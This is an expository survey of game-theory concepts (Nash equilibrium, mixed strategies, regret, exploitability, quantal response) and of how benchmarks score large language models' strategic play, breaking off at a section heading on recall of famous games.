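# Nash equilibrium and best-response benchmarks for strategic reasoning in large language models

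## Games, best responses and Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player in a game, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. To test large language models, researchers describe a game to a model, record its choices, and compare them with an equilibrium or with the best response, which is the strategy that would earn the most against a particular opponent. A choice can match one of these benchmarks without matching the other.

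Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Chess is the standard example, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* adds elections, wage bargaining and the arms race. Formally, *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a game by its players, a finite set of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of strategies. When all players move once and simultaneously, a pure strategy is an action, such as "cooperate".

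A payoff represents how a player ranks an outcome, based on everything the player cares about, which can include avoiding guilt as well as earning money. This is easy to forget with language models, where the payoffs are usually points or dollars in a prompt and the researcher has to assume that the model is trying to earn them.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In every cell of the table the row player's payoff comes first.

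| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore Row's best response to either action, and because the game is symmetric, it is also Column's. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

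Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. A player who switches to cooperation while the other still defects drops from 1 to 0, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium (here the only one). Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe an equilibrium as a set of strategies that nobody would want to reconsider if all the players announced theirs at once. Mutual cooperation fails this test because each player, hearing that the other will cooperate, would rather defect. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Game Theory*, each player's action must be optimal given that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs must be correct, so a player can miss equilibrium by failing either condition.

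The prisoner's dilemma began as an experiment that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, ran in January 1950 to show that equilibrium would not necessarily predict what people do. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, saw their payoffs on a blackboard and made up the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Holt and Roth note that people in that experiment and a great many later ones often cooperated to some degree.

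### Matching pennies

Each player shows heads or tails. Row wins a penny from Column if the coins match, and loses one if they differ.

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

This is a zero-sum game because one player's gain is always the other's loss. No pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium, since the losing player would always switch. The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which are plans that choose among actions with set probabilities, such as tossing a coin to decide.

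To find the equilibrium probabilities, let Column show heads with probability *q*. Row's expected payoff from heads is *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−1), or 2*q* − 1, and from tails it is 1 − 2*q*. If *q* is above one half, Row's best response is to always show heads. But Column's best response to that is to always show tails, so *q* cannot be above one half in equilibrium. The same argument with heads and tails swapped rules out *q* below one half, so *q* must be 1/2. The same reasoning about Column's payoffs shows that Row must also show heads with probability one half. Each player's expected payoff is then zero.

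A player gains nothing directly by mixing, since heads, tails and any mix of the two all earn zero on average against a 50/50 opponent. Row mixes so that Column has no pattern to exploit, so Row's probabilities depend on *Column's* payoffs. This dependence is clear in an uneven version of the game, which *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) borrows from the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. Row's prize for matching on one action, Top, is *k* times a base prize. Even as *k* rises, Row still plays Top exactly half the time in equilibrium, because Column's prizes have not changed. Column adjusts instead, playing the matching action, Left, with probability 1/*k*, or one time in eight when *k* = 8.

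An old objection to mixed strategies, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Luce and Raiffa, is that a player has no reason to follow the coin once it has landed, because every action in the mix has the same expected payoff. This is true in a single round against an opponent playing the equilibrium strategy. The player has a reason to follow the coin only when someone can learn how the player tends to choose.

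With mixed strategies allowed, Nash proved, every finite game has at least one equilibrium. Many have more.

### The Stag Hunt

Two hunters can go after a stag, which takes both of them, or settle for a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Column: stag | Column: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column hunts stag, Row's best response is stag (2 against 1). If Column hunts hare, Row's best response is hare (1 against 0). Stag with stag is an equilibrium, and so is hare with hare. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each hunter chooses stag with probability 1/2, because a hunter who expects the other to choose stag with probability *p* earns 2*p* on average from stag and 1 from hare, and these are equal at *p* = 1/2.

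The definition of equilibrium does not determine what a hunter should do. Both hunters prefer the stag, and if they can talk beforehand, they may well reassure each other enough to hunt it. But a hunter who doubts the partner does better with the hare, and a partner who suspects this doubt should choose the hare too. In Thomas Schelling's theory of focal points, players converge on whatever stands out to them both, perhaps because of a name or a shared past, and the payoff table leaves out that sort of information. Nash already had a case of this in 1951, a small example with two equilibria in pure strategies. He remarked that empirical tests showed a tendency toward one of them, but nothing in his theory accounted for it.

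A repeated game can have many more equilibria than a single round. If two players know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times, they have no reason to cooperate in the tenth round, hence none in the ninth, and so on back to the first. If they do not know when the game will end, each can cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. With the payoffs above, defecting against such a player gains 2 once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3), so cooperation is an equilibrium whenever the next round counts for at least half as much as the present one. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium too. The folk theorem shows that a vast range of other patterns can also be equilibria, so saying that a model "played the equilibrium" in an open-ended repeated game means little without specifying which one.

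### What equilibrium play guarantees

These problems disappear in two-player zero-sum games. In any equilibrium, Row has some expected payoff *v*. Column's strategy is a best response to Row's, which in a zero-sum game means that it minimizes Row's expected payoff. Row can therefore guarantee at least *v* by keeping to the equilibrium strategy. By the same argument, Column can hold Row to at most *v*. This number is called the value of the game, and it is zero in matching pennies.

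The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that needs no mixed strategies. Depending on Column's choice, Row gets 1, 3 or 6 from the first action, 7, 5 or 5 from the second, and 3, 4 or 10 from the third. Row's worst cases are 1, 5 and 3, so Row can secure 5 with the second action. Column loses whatever Row wins, so Column's worst cases are losses of 7, 5 and 10, and the second action limits the loss to 5. The value of the game is therefore 5. If a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, any equilibrium strategy of Row's forms an equilibrium with any of Column's, so it does not matter which equilibrium each player has in mind.

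The guaranteed average payoff is only a minimum, and it is sometimes low. In matching pennies, a player who mixes 50/50 averages zero even against an opponent who always shows heads. If the player who wins on a match notices the pattern and shows heads every time, they win a penny a round but give up the guarantee.

The argument fails outside this class of games, because hurting Row is no longer necessarily the same as helping Column. In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag is part of an equilibrium, but a player who hunts stag while the other hunts hare gets 0, when hunting hare would have earned 1. The argument can also fail with more than two players. Facebook AI illustrates this in its account of the six-player poker program Pluribus with the Lemonade Stand game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Equal spacing is an equilibrium,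 but there are infinitely many ways to space players equally. If each player chooses a position from a different equilibrium, they can end up bunched together even though each followed an exact equilibrium strategy.

### Prediction and standard

Economists use equilibrium as a prediction of what players will do, perhaps after some trial and error, and as a standard for advising them what to do. A departure from equilibrium means something different in each case. Holt and Roth justify the second use by pointing out that if an adviser tells every player what to do and the advice is not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better to ignore it.

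Holt and Roth describe many experimental games in which behaviour converges quickly to equilibrium and many in which equilibrium predictions are persistently wrong. Goeree and Holt got both kinds of result from nearly the same game. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* reports that their 50 subjects came very close to 50/50 in the symmetric version, but that 96% of Row players chose Top when Top carried the big prize, and 92% chose Bottom when the big prize moved there. Such failures are perhaps unsurprising, because equilibrium play in a single encounter requires players to know what the others will do, or at least what the others expect.

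Nash equilibrium is best supported as a standard in two-player zero-sum games. Carnegie Mellon University stated in 2019 that every AI with superhuman skill at two-player games had achieved it by approximating a Nash equilibrium. It gave the example of Libratus, which beat four poker professionals over 120,000 hands. In other games, how well the equilibrium strategy does depends on whether the other players follow it too. For example, if Column plays the uneven pennies game at *k* = 8 against people who choose Top 96% of the time, the equilibrium mix would earn about 1.85 times the base prize, while always playing Right would earn 1.96 times.

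### Language models as players

Researchers began putting language models into such games in earnest in 2023, for several reasons. Guo's *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) explored whether GPT models could serve as a tool for social science, using prompts in place of on-screen laboratory instructions. In *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman wanted agents that could handle a new game without retraining. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues expected that models would soon interact constantly with people and each other, and that games developed to study human behaviour might make opaque systems easier to understand.

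These aims require different standards. In Foster's experiment, all six models chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies at *k* = 8 when allowed to reason. They did badly by the standard of equilibrium, but their choices closely matched those of Goeree and Holt's human subjects.

It also matters whether a test measures a model's ability to compute an equilibrium, to play it, or to best-respond to its actual opponent, because success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

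Early studies found that models could know or compute a mixed equilibrium and still fail to play it. In *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024), Silva found that a model with the equilibrium of matching pennies in its stored knowledge could not play it. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), Yang and Zhang found that models worked out the right mixture and then failed to carry it out. Newer models still have this problem. Foster read a random sample of 68 replies from the uneven pennies game. Every sampled reply from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and every one from Claude Haiku 5.5 in the Column role, worked out the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

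Part of the trouble is that the models randomize inaccurately. When Foster told them which probabilities to use, with no opponent and no prizes, their choice frequencies missed the targets by an average of 15 to 19 percentage points when they reasoned before choosing. Access to a random number generator cut the error to 3 points or less. In the game, the generator helped only the models that used it and then chose well. Gemma 4 drew a number in only 7% of its decisions when Row's prize was large. Even with the generator available, an opponent who had studied past choices could have earned roughly 4 to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models.

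Playing a best response is a separate skill from playing an equilibrium strategy. In matching pennies, every action is a best response to a 50/50 opponent, so a model that always shows heads makes no mistake by that measure, though anyone who notices the habit can win a penny from it every round. Against an opponent with a pattern, the model has to form a correct belief and then act on it, and either step can fail. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical readouts on the internal states of three open-weight models to recover what each had inferred about hidden facts such as the opponent's strategy. Acting optimally on those inferences would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. That figure may not apply to current systems, because the models were modest and the prompt for the repeated matrix games allowed only a one-letter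 answer with no written reasoning, but the models tested were clearly weak at acting on their beliefs.

A model's choices also depend on what it believes about its opponent. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), the model chose better when it identified its opponent correctly, mostly where the best response was to cooperate. Where the best response was to defect, the model tended to defect even when it was unsure of its opponent. In earlier work by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 was told that its partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma of known length would defect once and then always cooperate. GPT-4 defected in every round, which is the best response to such a partner. In Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game whose players prefer different meeting points, GPT-4 could predict the choices of a partner who alternated between the two points but failed to match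 them. It coordinated better when the researchers had it state its prediction before choosing.

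## How a model's play is turned into a score

To score a model's play, researchers have to infer its strategy from its choices, such as a list of heads and tails or the log of a card game. They also have to decide what to compare that strategy with, and both steps affect the score.

Matching pennies shows how much the choice of measure matters. In its only equilibrium, each player tosses a fair coin every round. Of three players who do something else, one shows heads at random 70% of the time, one alternates heads and tails, and one always shows heads. An opponent can beat all three, but every measure below except exploitability gives at least one of them a perfect score.

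### Equilibrium accuracy

The simplest score is a proportion:

equilibrium accuracy = choices that match a Nash equilibrium ÷ all choices

Checking whether a model's play matches an equilibrium requires only the choices and a list of the game's equilibria. The check is simple in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection is the only equilibrium action, but researchers still have to say whether they are counting choices or outcomes. If Row defects while Column cooperates, half of the choices match the equilibrium, but the outcome does not. The distinction matters more in the Stag Hunt, where stag and hare each belong to an equilibrium. Every choice then counts as a match, and only a count of outcomes shows when one player chose stag and the other chose hare.

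In matching pennies the score is useless. Heads and tails both belong to the equilibrium, so all three flawed players get 100%.

Accuracy also counts every miss equally, whether the player loses a hundredth of a point or a thousand points. Matching the equilibrium does not necessarily give the players a good result. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports equilibrium accuracy separately from utilitarian accuracy, the share of outcomes that maximise the players' total payoff, because the two measures differ by design in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken, where each of two drivers wants the other to swerve.

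### Nash distance

Nash distance uses the frequencies of the actions. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, compute it as

*d* = √( sum of (observed frequency − equilibrium probability)² )

where the sum runs over every action of both players. If the game has several equilibria, *d* is the distance to the nearest one.

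A player who shows heads 70% of the time has frequencies of 0.7 and 0.3, each 0.2 away from one half. The individual distance is √(0.04 + 0.04), or about 0.28. If both players do this, the joint distance is 0.4.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who always cooperate have frequencies of 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, and the equilibrium reverses these. The four differences of 1 add up to 4, so *d* = 2, the maximum. Yet each player earns 3 a round instead of 1, which triples joint welfare from 2 to 6. The formula does not include payoffs, so *d* does not reflect this gain.

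Distances from different games are hard to compare for the same reason. In the Stag Hunt from the previous section, the worst possible score is 1. A pair gets this score when one player always hunts stag and the other always hunts hare, since the mixed equilibrium is never further away than that. By this measure, that pair, which never coordinates, is half as far from equilibrium as a pair that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

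Frequencies also leave out the order of play. A player who alternates heads and tails has a Nash distance of 0 but loses every round to an opponent who predicts the next coin. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found this when they had older open-weight models play copies of themselves for 50 rounds, always giving their most likely answer. Two Llama-3-70B players alternated in step, as did two Qwen2.5-72B players. In both matches, the Nash distance was 0.000 but Player A won all 50 rounds, even though Player B's prompt showed that B won when the coins differed.

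The same experiment also included Battle of the Sexes, where the players earn 2 and 1 if they meet at the opera, 1 and 2 if they meet at the football, and nothing if they miss each other. Two copies of Qwen2.5-32B alternated between the venues exactly out of step, so they missed each other 50 times and earned nothing. Their distance was 0.333. If they had alternated in step, they would have met every time and averaged 1.5 each, but the distance would have been the same because they would have chosen each venue just as often.

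Pooling replies from different prompts can also hide a pattern. In the symmetric version of the pennies game, Gemma 4 played Row and reasoned before choosing, and in all 1,440 replies it chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Foster listed each action first in half of the prompts, so each action's pooled share was exactly one half, even though every choice was predictable from the prompt.

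Showing models their own past choices does not fix this. When Foster asked for a 50/50 mix and showed each model what it had chosen so far, five of the six models switched actions in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each action, while independent tosses would produce about 12 such sequences. In matching pennies, an opponent who always bet on a switch would win an average of 0.6 a round from a player who switches 80% of the time, which is more than any opponent could win from the player who chooses heads 70% of the time.

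### Regret

To say what a mistake costs, a measure has to include payoffs. The regret of an action is

regret = payoff of the best response − payoff of the action taken

with both payoffs computed against the same opponent. Suppose that Column shows heads 70% of the time. Row then expects 0.4 from heads and −0.4 from tails, so heads has no regret and tails has a regret of 0.8. A Row player who tosses a fair coin, as in equilibrium, has an average regret of 0.4.

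Calculating regret requires the payoffs and the opponent's strategy. Researchers can use the true strategy if they wrote it themselves, an estimate from past rounds, or the model's stated belief. In matching pennies, a model that is trying to match its opponent and plays tails because it wrongly expects tails has no regret against its belief but a large regret against the real opponent. Comparing the two helps separate bad predictions from bad decisions. Researchers can also use the action the opponent happened to take, but then the score depends partly on luck, because the loser of each round has a regret of 2 even if both players toss fair coins.

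Against a 50/50 opponent, every action in matching pennies has zero regret.

Regret calculations also hold the opponent's moves fixed, which can mislead in repeated games. In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating has a regret of 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Two players who cooperate for 50 rounds therefore each build up a regret of 100. But if each would have answered a defection by defecting for the rest of the game, either player could have gained the extra 2 points only once.

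### Exploitability

Regret requires someone to name an opponent. Exploitability uses the worst one. For each player, one calculates how much that player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put, then adds up the gains:

NashConv = (Row's best-response payoff − Row's payoff) + (Column's best-response payoff − Column's payoff)

The sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' current payoffs cancel, so the sum equals the most Row could earn against Column's strategy minus the least Row's strategy could earn against any strategy of Column's.

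If the 70% player is Row and Column plays a fair coin, Row cannot gain anything by switching strategies. Column can gain by always showing tails, because Row then loses 70% of rounds and wins 30%, for an average loss of 0.4. NashConv is therefore 0.4.

Papers report this quantity on different scales, often under the same name. *StratFormer* (2026) halves NashConv to get exploitability per player, which would be 0.2 here. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides NashConv by twice the range of payoffs in the table. Payoffs in matching pennies run from −1 to +1, a range of 2, so the divisor is 4 and the result would be 0.1.

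Nie and colleagues ask a model to write out mixed strategies for both players, sample four answers, and count the game as solved if the best one has an exploitability below 0.10. In matching pennies, a pair with one player at 69% heads and the other at 50% would pass. Taking the best of four is also generous. On unseen five-by-five tables, one of their trained models succeeded 61% of the time by this rule and 33% when only its first answer counted. Low exploitability is evidence of skill only if a dummy player that gives every action the same probability does worse. Nie and colleagues scored such a player, and on the largest tables with normally distributed payoffs it passed every time, because equal mixing is nearly optimal there.

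Calculating exploitability requires a player's whole strategy, including what the player would do in situations that never came up, but not a list of equilibria. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes how to calculate it exactly for a trained game-playing program. The researchers query the program at every information set, meaning every combination of things a player might know when choosing a move. They then work back through the full game tree to find each player's best response, weighting every deal of the cards by its true probability.

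Estimating a language model's strategy takes many replies because each probability has to come from repeated sampling. The small test game in *StratFormer* has 936 information sets. Foster collected 40 replies per prompt from the open-weight models. At that rate, scoring one model on this game under one prompt wording would take more than 37,000 replies.

Sampling also exaggerates exploitability. If a player chooses moves by tossing a fair coin, ten tosses usually won't split evenly, and an opponent who picks the best response after seeing them will appear to win about 0.25 a round, even though the player has no weakness. Foster avoided this by randomly splitting each prompt's replies into two halves, choosing the opponent's best response on one half and measuring its payoff on the other.

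When a game is too large to calculate an exact best response, researchers can train a second program to beat the one being tested. *NashPG* (2025) trains such an exploiter for 10,000 updates and also runs 1,024 head-to-head games against each rival method. If the exploiter doesn't find the best response, the tested program will seem harder to exploit than it is.

Exploitability depends on how the researcher describes the strategy. For the player who alternates heads and tails in matching pennies, it is zero if the strategy is recorded as "heads half of the time", but a penny per round if the description includes how each choice depends on the previous coin. An exploitability score computed from pooled frequencies therefore misses the alternating pattern, as Nash distance does.

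The term "exploitability" fits only some games. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that it traditionally applied only to two-player zero-sum games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators could each gain 2 by defecting, so NashConv is 4. That sum counts what each player could gain by defecting, but not the 3 that a cooperator would lose if the partner defected.

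Exploitability still has a practical advantage in these other games, because checking a proposed set of strategies is much easier than finding an equilibrium. The check requires only a best response for each player. Computers can find an equilibrium quickly in a two-player zero-sum game, but the general problem is PPAD-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method and most experts doubt one exists.

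### Payoff against an equilibrium opponent

A cheaper test is to have the model play against an equilibrium strategy and record its average result:

loss = value of the game − average payoff against the equilibrium strategy

Researchers need one computed strategy and enough rounds to average out luck. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) used a poker program that approximates equilibrium in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Over 5,000 hands, the best language model tested, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). A player who always folds loses about 65. The results were corrected for luck with a method that cuts the number of hands needed tenfold.

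Here is how the three flawed pennies players do on this test, with a fair coin for comparison. Payoffs are pennies per round.

| Player | Individual Nash distance | Payoff against a 50/50 opponent | Payoff against a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads 70% of the time, at random | 0.28 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Alternates heads and tails | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Always heads | 0.71 | 0 | −1 |

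Provost and colleagues divide mistakes into two kinds. A value error is an action that loses expected payoff even against an equilibrium opponent, so a player at equilibrium never takes it. A frequency error is an action that belongs to the equilibrium but that the player takes too often or too rarely. It lowers the player's expected payoff only if the opponent adapts to it. An equilibrium strategy does not adapt, so playing against one reveals only value errors and gives the same expected score to players who differ only in their frequency errors.

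Neither matching pennies nor rock-paper-scissors, the example Provost and colleagues use, has value errors. To create one, suppose Row can also keep the coin hidden and pay Column half a penny. Tossing a fair coin earns zero on average whatever Column does, so paying is always a waste. A player who pays 10% of the time and otherwise tosses fairly loses an average of 0.05 a round to any opponent. The equilibrium test ranks this player below the one who always shows heads, even though the one who always shows heads would lose more to an observant opponent.

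Both kinds of error matter in more complex games, and a study can look for them separately. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) solved 27 computer-generated betting games and had ten models play against the solutions. The five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips a deal, so they lost almost nothing to value errors. They also rarely randomised as the equilibrium does, which could not have been detected from the break-even result. A partial exploitability test estimated that a best response to such play could win about 0.06 chips a deal from the strongest models and 0.13 from the weakest. The test assumed that the rest of a model's strategy followed the equilibrium, so an opponent who exploited all of a model's habits together might win more.

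A strategy can score well against a fixed opponent that is not at equilibrium by exploiting that opponent's particular flaws, and then do badly against anyone else. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had language models write game-playing programs, and addressed this problem by making the best program so far the next opponent.

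### Small changes in payoffs

Suppose Row earns 1.00 from action A and 0.99 from action B, whatever Column does. Row's equilibrium action is A. If the researcher lowers A's payoff to 0.98, the equilibrium action becomes B. A model that chooses A both times falls from 100% equilibrium accuracy to 0%, while its regret rises from 0 to 0.01.

Nie and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-player zero-sum payoff tables. If both players' strategies stay fixed and each payoff changes by at most δ, any expected payoff also changes by at most δ, because it is a weighted average of entries in the table. The best payoff that Row could get and the lowest payoff that Column could hold Row to therefore each change by at most δ. NashConv is the difference between these two numbers, so it changes by at most 2δ.

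A tiny change in payoffs can sharply change the equilibrium that a solver returns, and with it the answer counted as correct. Nie and colleagues show this with matching pennies played for a stake of ε. For any stake above zero, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. At a stake of exactly zero, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, and common solvers return an extreme case, such as both players always showing heads.

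Nash distance can also jump when the stake changes slightly. In matching pennies with stake ε, two players who always show heads are at a Nash distance of 1 for any positive ε and 0 when ε is zero. Their NashConv is 2ε, so it shrinks gradually to zero as the stake does.

The guarantee covers raw exploitability. Nie and colleagues divide exploitability by the range of payoffs for their scores, and the guarantee can then fail if that range changes. For example, the pair that always shows heads scores 0.5 at every positive stake. The theorem also applies to fixed strategies, and a model may well change its answer when the numbers change. Nie and colleagues offered the theorem as a reason why training a model to reduce exploitability might carry over to new kinds of payoffs better than training it to copy a solver, but their repeated training runs did not show a stable advantage.

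### Quantal response equilibrium

All of these measures start from perfect play and record how far a player falls short. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey took another approach in 1995 with quantal response equilibrium, which builds mistakes into the prediction. Players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always, and each player's payoffs take the others' mistakes into account. (Level-k reasoning, a rival model, attributes departures from equilibrium to players who think only a few steps ahead.)

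The usual version follows the logit rule. One way to derive it is to imagine a player who values expected payoff and also, to some degree, unpredictability. The player picks a probability *P*(*a*) for each action *a*, with expected payoff *U*(*a*), so as to maximise

sum of *P*(*a*) × *U*(*a*) + (1/λ) × *H*

where *H* is the entropy, minus the sum of *P*(*a*) ln *P*(*a*), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The parameter λ (lambda) sets how much payoffs matter relative to unpredictability.

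Now move a sliver of probability from action *b* to action *a*. Per unit moved, expected payoff changes by *U*(*a*) − *U*(*b*), and the entropy term changes by (1/λ)(ln *P*(*b*) − ln *P*(*a*)). At the maximum these two changes cancel, which gives

ln [*P*(*a*) / *P*(*b*)] = λ [*U*(*a*) − *U*(*b*)]

The logarithm of the odds is proportional to the difference in payoffs. Since the probabilities have to add up to 1,

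*P*(*a*) = exp[λ*U*(*a*)] ÷ sum over all actions *b* of exp[λ*U*(*b*)]

At λ = 0 the player picks at random. As λ grows, the player approaches a best response, and *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves that for reasonable values of λ it earns nearly as much as a best response would. In the derivation, the entropy term with two actions is at most 0.69/λ, so the player gives up no more than that in payoff.

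For a quantal response equilibrium, every player has to follow this rule against the others' actual probabilities. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let both players cooperate with probability *c*. Cooperating earns 3*c* on average. Defecting earns 5*c* + (1 − *c*), or 1 + 4*c*, so its advantage is 1 + *c*. The logit rule then requires

*c* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[λ(1 + *c*)])

The probability of cooperating appears on both sides of the equation, so we solve for it by repeated substitution. At λ = 1, a first guess of 0.5 on the right gives 0.18 on the left. Substituting 0.18 gives 0.23, and further substitutions settle at about 0.227. The probability falls to about 0.10 at λ = 2 and below 0.01 at λ = 5.

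Quantal response equilibrium is also a better predictor than Nash equilibrium of how people and language models play the uneven pennies game. If Row's prize is eight times the base prize, payoffs are measured in units of the base prize, and λ = 1, it predicts that Row will choose Top about 84% of the time.

#### Fitting lambda to a model's choices

To estimate λ, researchers look for the value that would make the observed choices most probable. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, write this as

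fitted λ = the λ that maximises the sum of ln *P*(observed choice, given λ and the opponent's expected play)

The same choices can produce different values of λ, depending on what Row expects Column to do. If the earlier player who shows heads 70% of the time is Row, the log odds of heads are ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If Row expects Column to show heads 60% of the time, heads is worth 0.4 more than tails and the fitted λ is 2.1. If Row expects 55%, the advantage is 0.2 and λ doubles to 4.2. If Row expects 50%, the two actions earn the same, and no value of λ fits better than any other.

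Lambda also depends on the units of payment, because the formula contains only the product λ*U*. If the researcher restates the Prisoner's Dilemma in cents instead of dollars, every payoff becomes 100 times larger, and a player who behaves exactly as before has a λ 100 times smaller. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) converts estimates of λ for people, which range from 4 to 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1, to a range of 800 to 3,200 for a market where typical values are about half a cent. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore also report λ multiplied by the average spread of payoffs in a decision, which cancels the units. Adding the same amount to every payoff does not change λ, which depends only on the differences between payoffs.

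Unlike people, language models have a temperature setting, which controls how often they pick something other than the most likely next word. Temperature enters the sampling formula in the same way that λ enters the logit rule, so the two are hard to separate. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), a model had to guess which of two boxes a coloured ball came from. Its fitted λ was effectively infinite at temperature 0, 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1. A ranking of models by λ may therefore partly reflect temperature, which is set in the software that calls the model.

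A low λ does not necessarily mean erratic play, either. When λ is zero or above, the rule's predicted cooperation rate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma cannot exceed one half. A player who always cooperates is completely consistent, but the best fit for that player is λ = 0, the value for someone choosing at random. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found something close to this in a repeated version of the game. The models cooperated in about nine in ten usable replies, and every λ that could be estimated was zero. Some of their earlier estimates had failed because of a software fault. They now treat λ as a summary of how choices vary with assumed payoffs and do not claim that it measures rationality.

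### The measures compared

| Measure | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium accuracy | Choices or outcomes; the game's equilibria | The cost of a miss; how often a player should mix; joint welfare |
| Nash distance | Action frequencies of both players; all equilibria | Payoffs; the order of play; patterns that pooling hides |
| Regret | Payoffs; a stated opponent or belief | Predictability, if the opponent is at equilibrium; effects on later rounds |
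| Exploitability (NashConv) | The complete strategy of every player; payoffs; best responses | Any pattern missing from the description of the strategy; joint welfare; harm from others, outside zero-sum games |
| Payoff against an equilibrium opponent | One equilibrium strategy; many rounds, or a correction for luck | Frequency errors; the ability to profit from a weak opponent |
| Fitted lambda | Choices; payoffs; an assumption about the opponent's play | The reason for a departure; differences in units and temperature, unless researchers correct for them |

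## Tests on payoff tables with known equilibria

A payoff table is the simplest setting for an equilibrium test, because the researcher can state the whole game in the prompt and compute the solution in advance. It is also the setting where the solution is most likely to have appeared in the model's training data.

### The first suites

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GTBench*, had language models play ten well-known games, including tic-tac-toe, Nim, a tiny form of poker and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They mainly scored results against an opponent:

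relative advantage = (model's score − opponent's score) ÷ (model's score + opponent's score)

In the zero-sum games, a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and a model that loses every match gets an overall score of −1. Every model scored about −1 against a standard search program in the four games without chance or hidden information. These scores show which player is stronger, but not how far either is from equilibrium.

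Duan and colleagues calculated regret for only two games, a blind auction and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. CodeLlama-34b, a model trained on code, had lower regret than GPT-4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it defected more often. A player who always defected without reading the payoff table would also have low regret.

*TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) covers payoff tables much more thoroughly, using every type of two-by-two game in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. Each player can rank the outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 tables. Swapping the rows or the columns only relabels the actions, so each game appears four times and there are 144 types. Of these, 108 have one equilibrium in pure strategies, 18 have two and 18 have none. The last 18 have only mixed equilibria, which the benchmark doesn't count, so the correct answer for them is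 an empty list.

The model acted as an outside observer and had to list every equilibrium of each table. The main score was the share of answers that matched the solution exactly, so naming only one of the Stag Hunt's two pure equilibria counted as wrong. GPT-4o scored 52% when it answered at once and 80% when it reasoned step by step. With reasoning, it scored 92% on games with one equilibrium, 54% on games with two and 35% on games with none. Among newer reasoning models, o3-mini scored 93% and Qwen3-32B 99%.

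Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o turn each table into five short stories on topics such as business, law and transport. Several models did worse on the stories. On games without a pure equilibrium, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the stories was less than a quarter of its score on the plain tables.

The stories may explain part of the drop. In the sample that Wang and colleagues print, a café owner called Sarah sets her prices while a large coffee chain decides whether to expand into her neighbourhood. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Sarah is better off whenever the chain expands. Most readers would assume the opposite, so a model could fail on such a story by applying common sense. The sample's summary of Sarah's preferences also contradicts its payoff table on two of the four outcomes.

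### Recall of famous games

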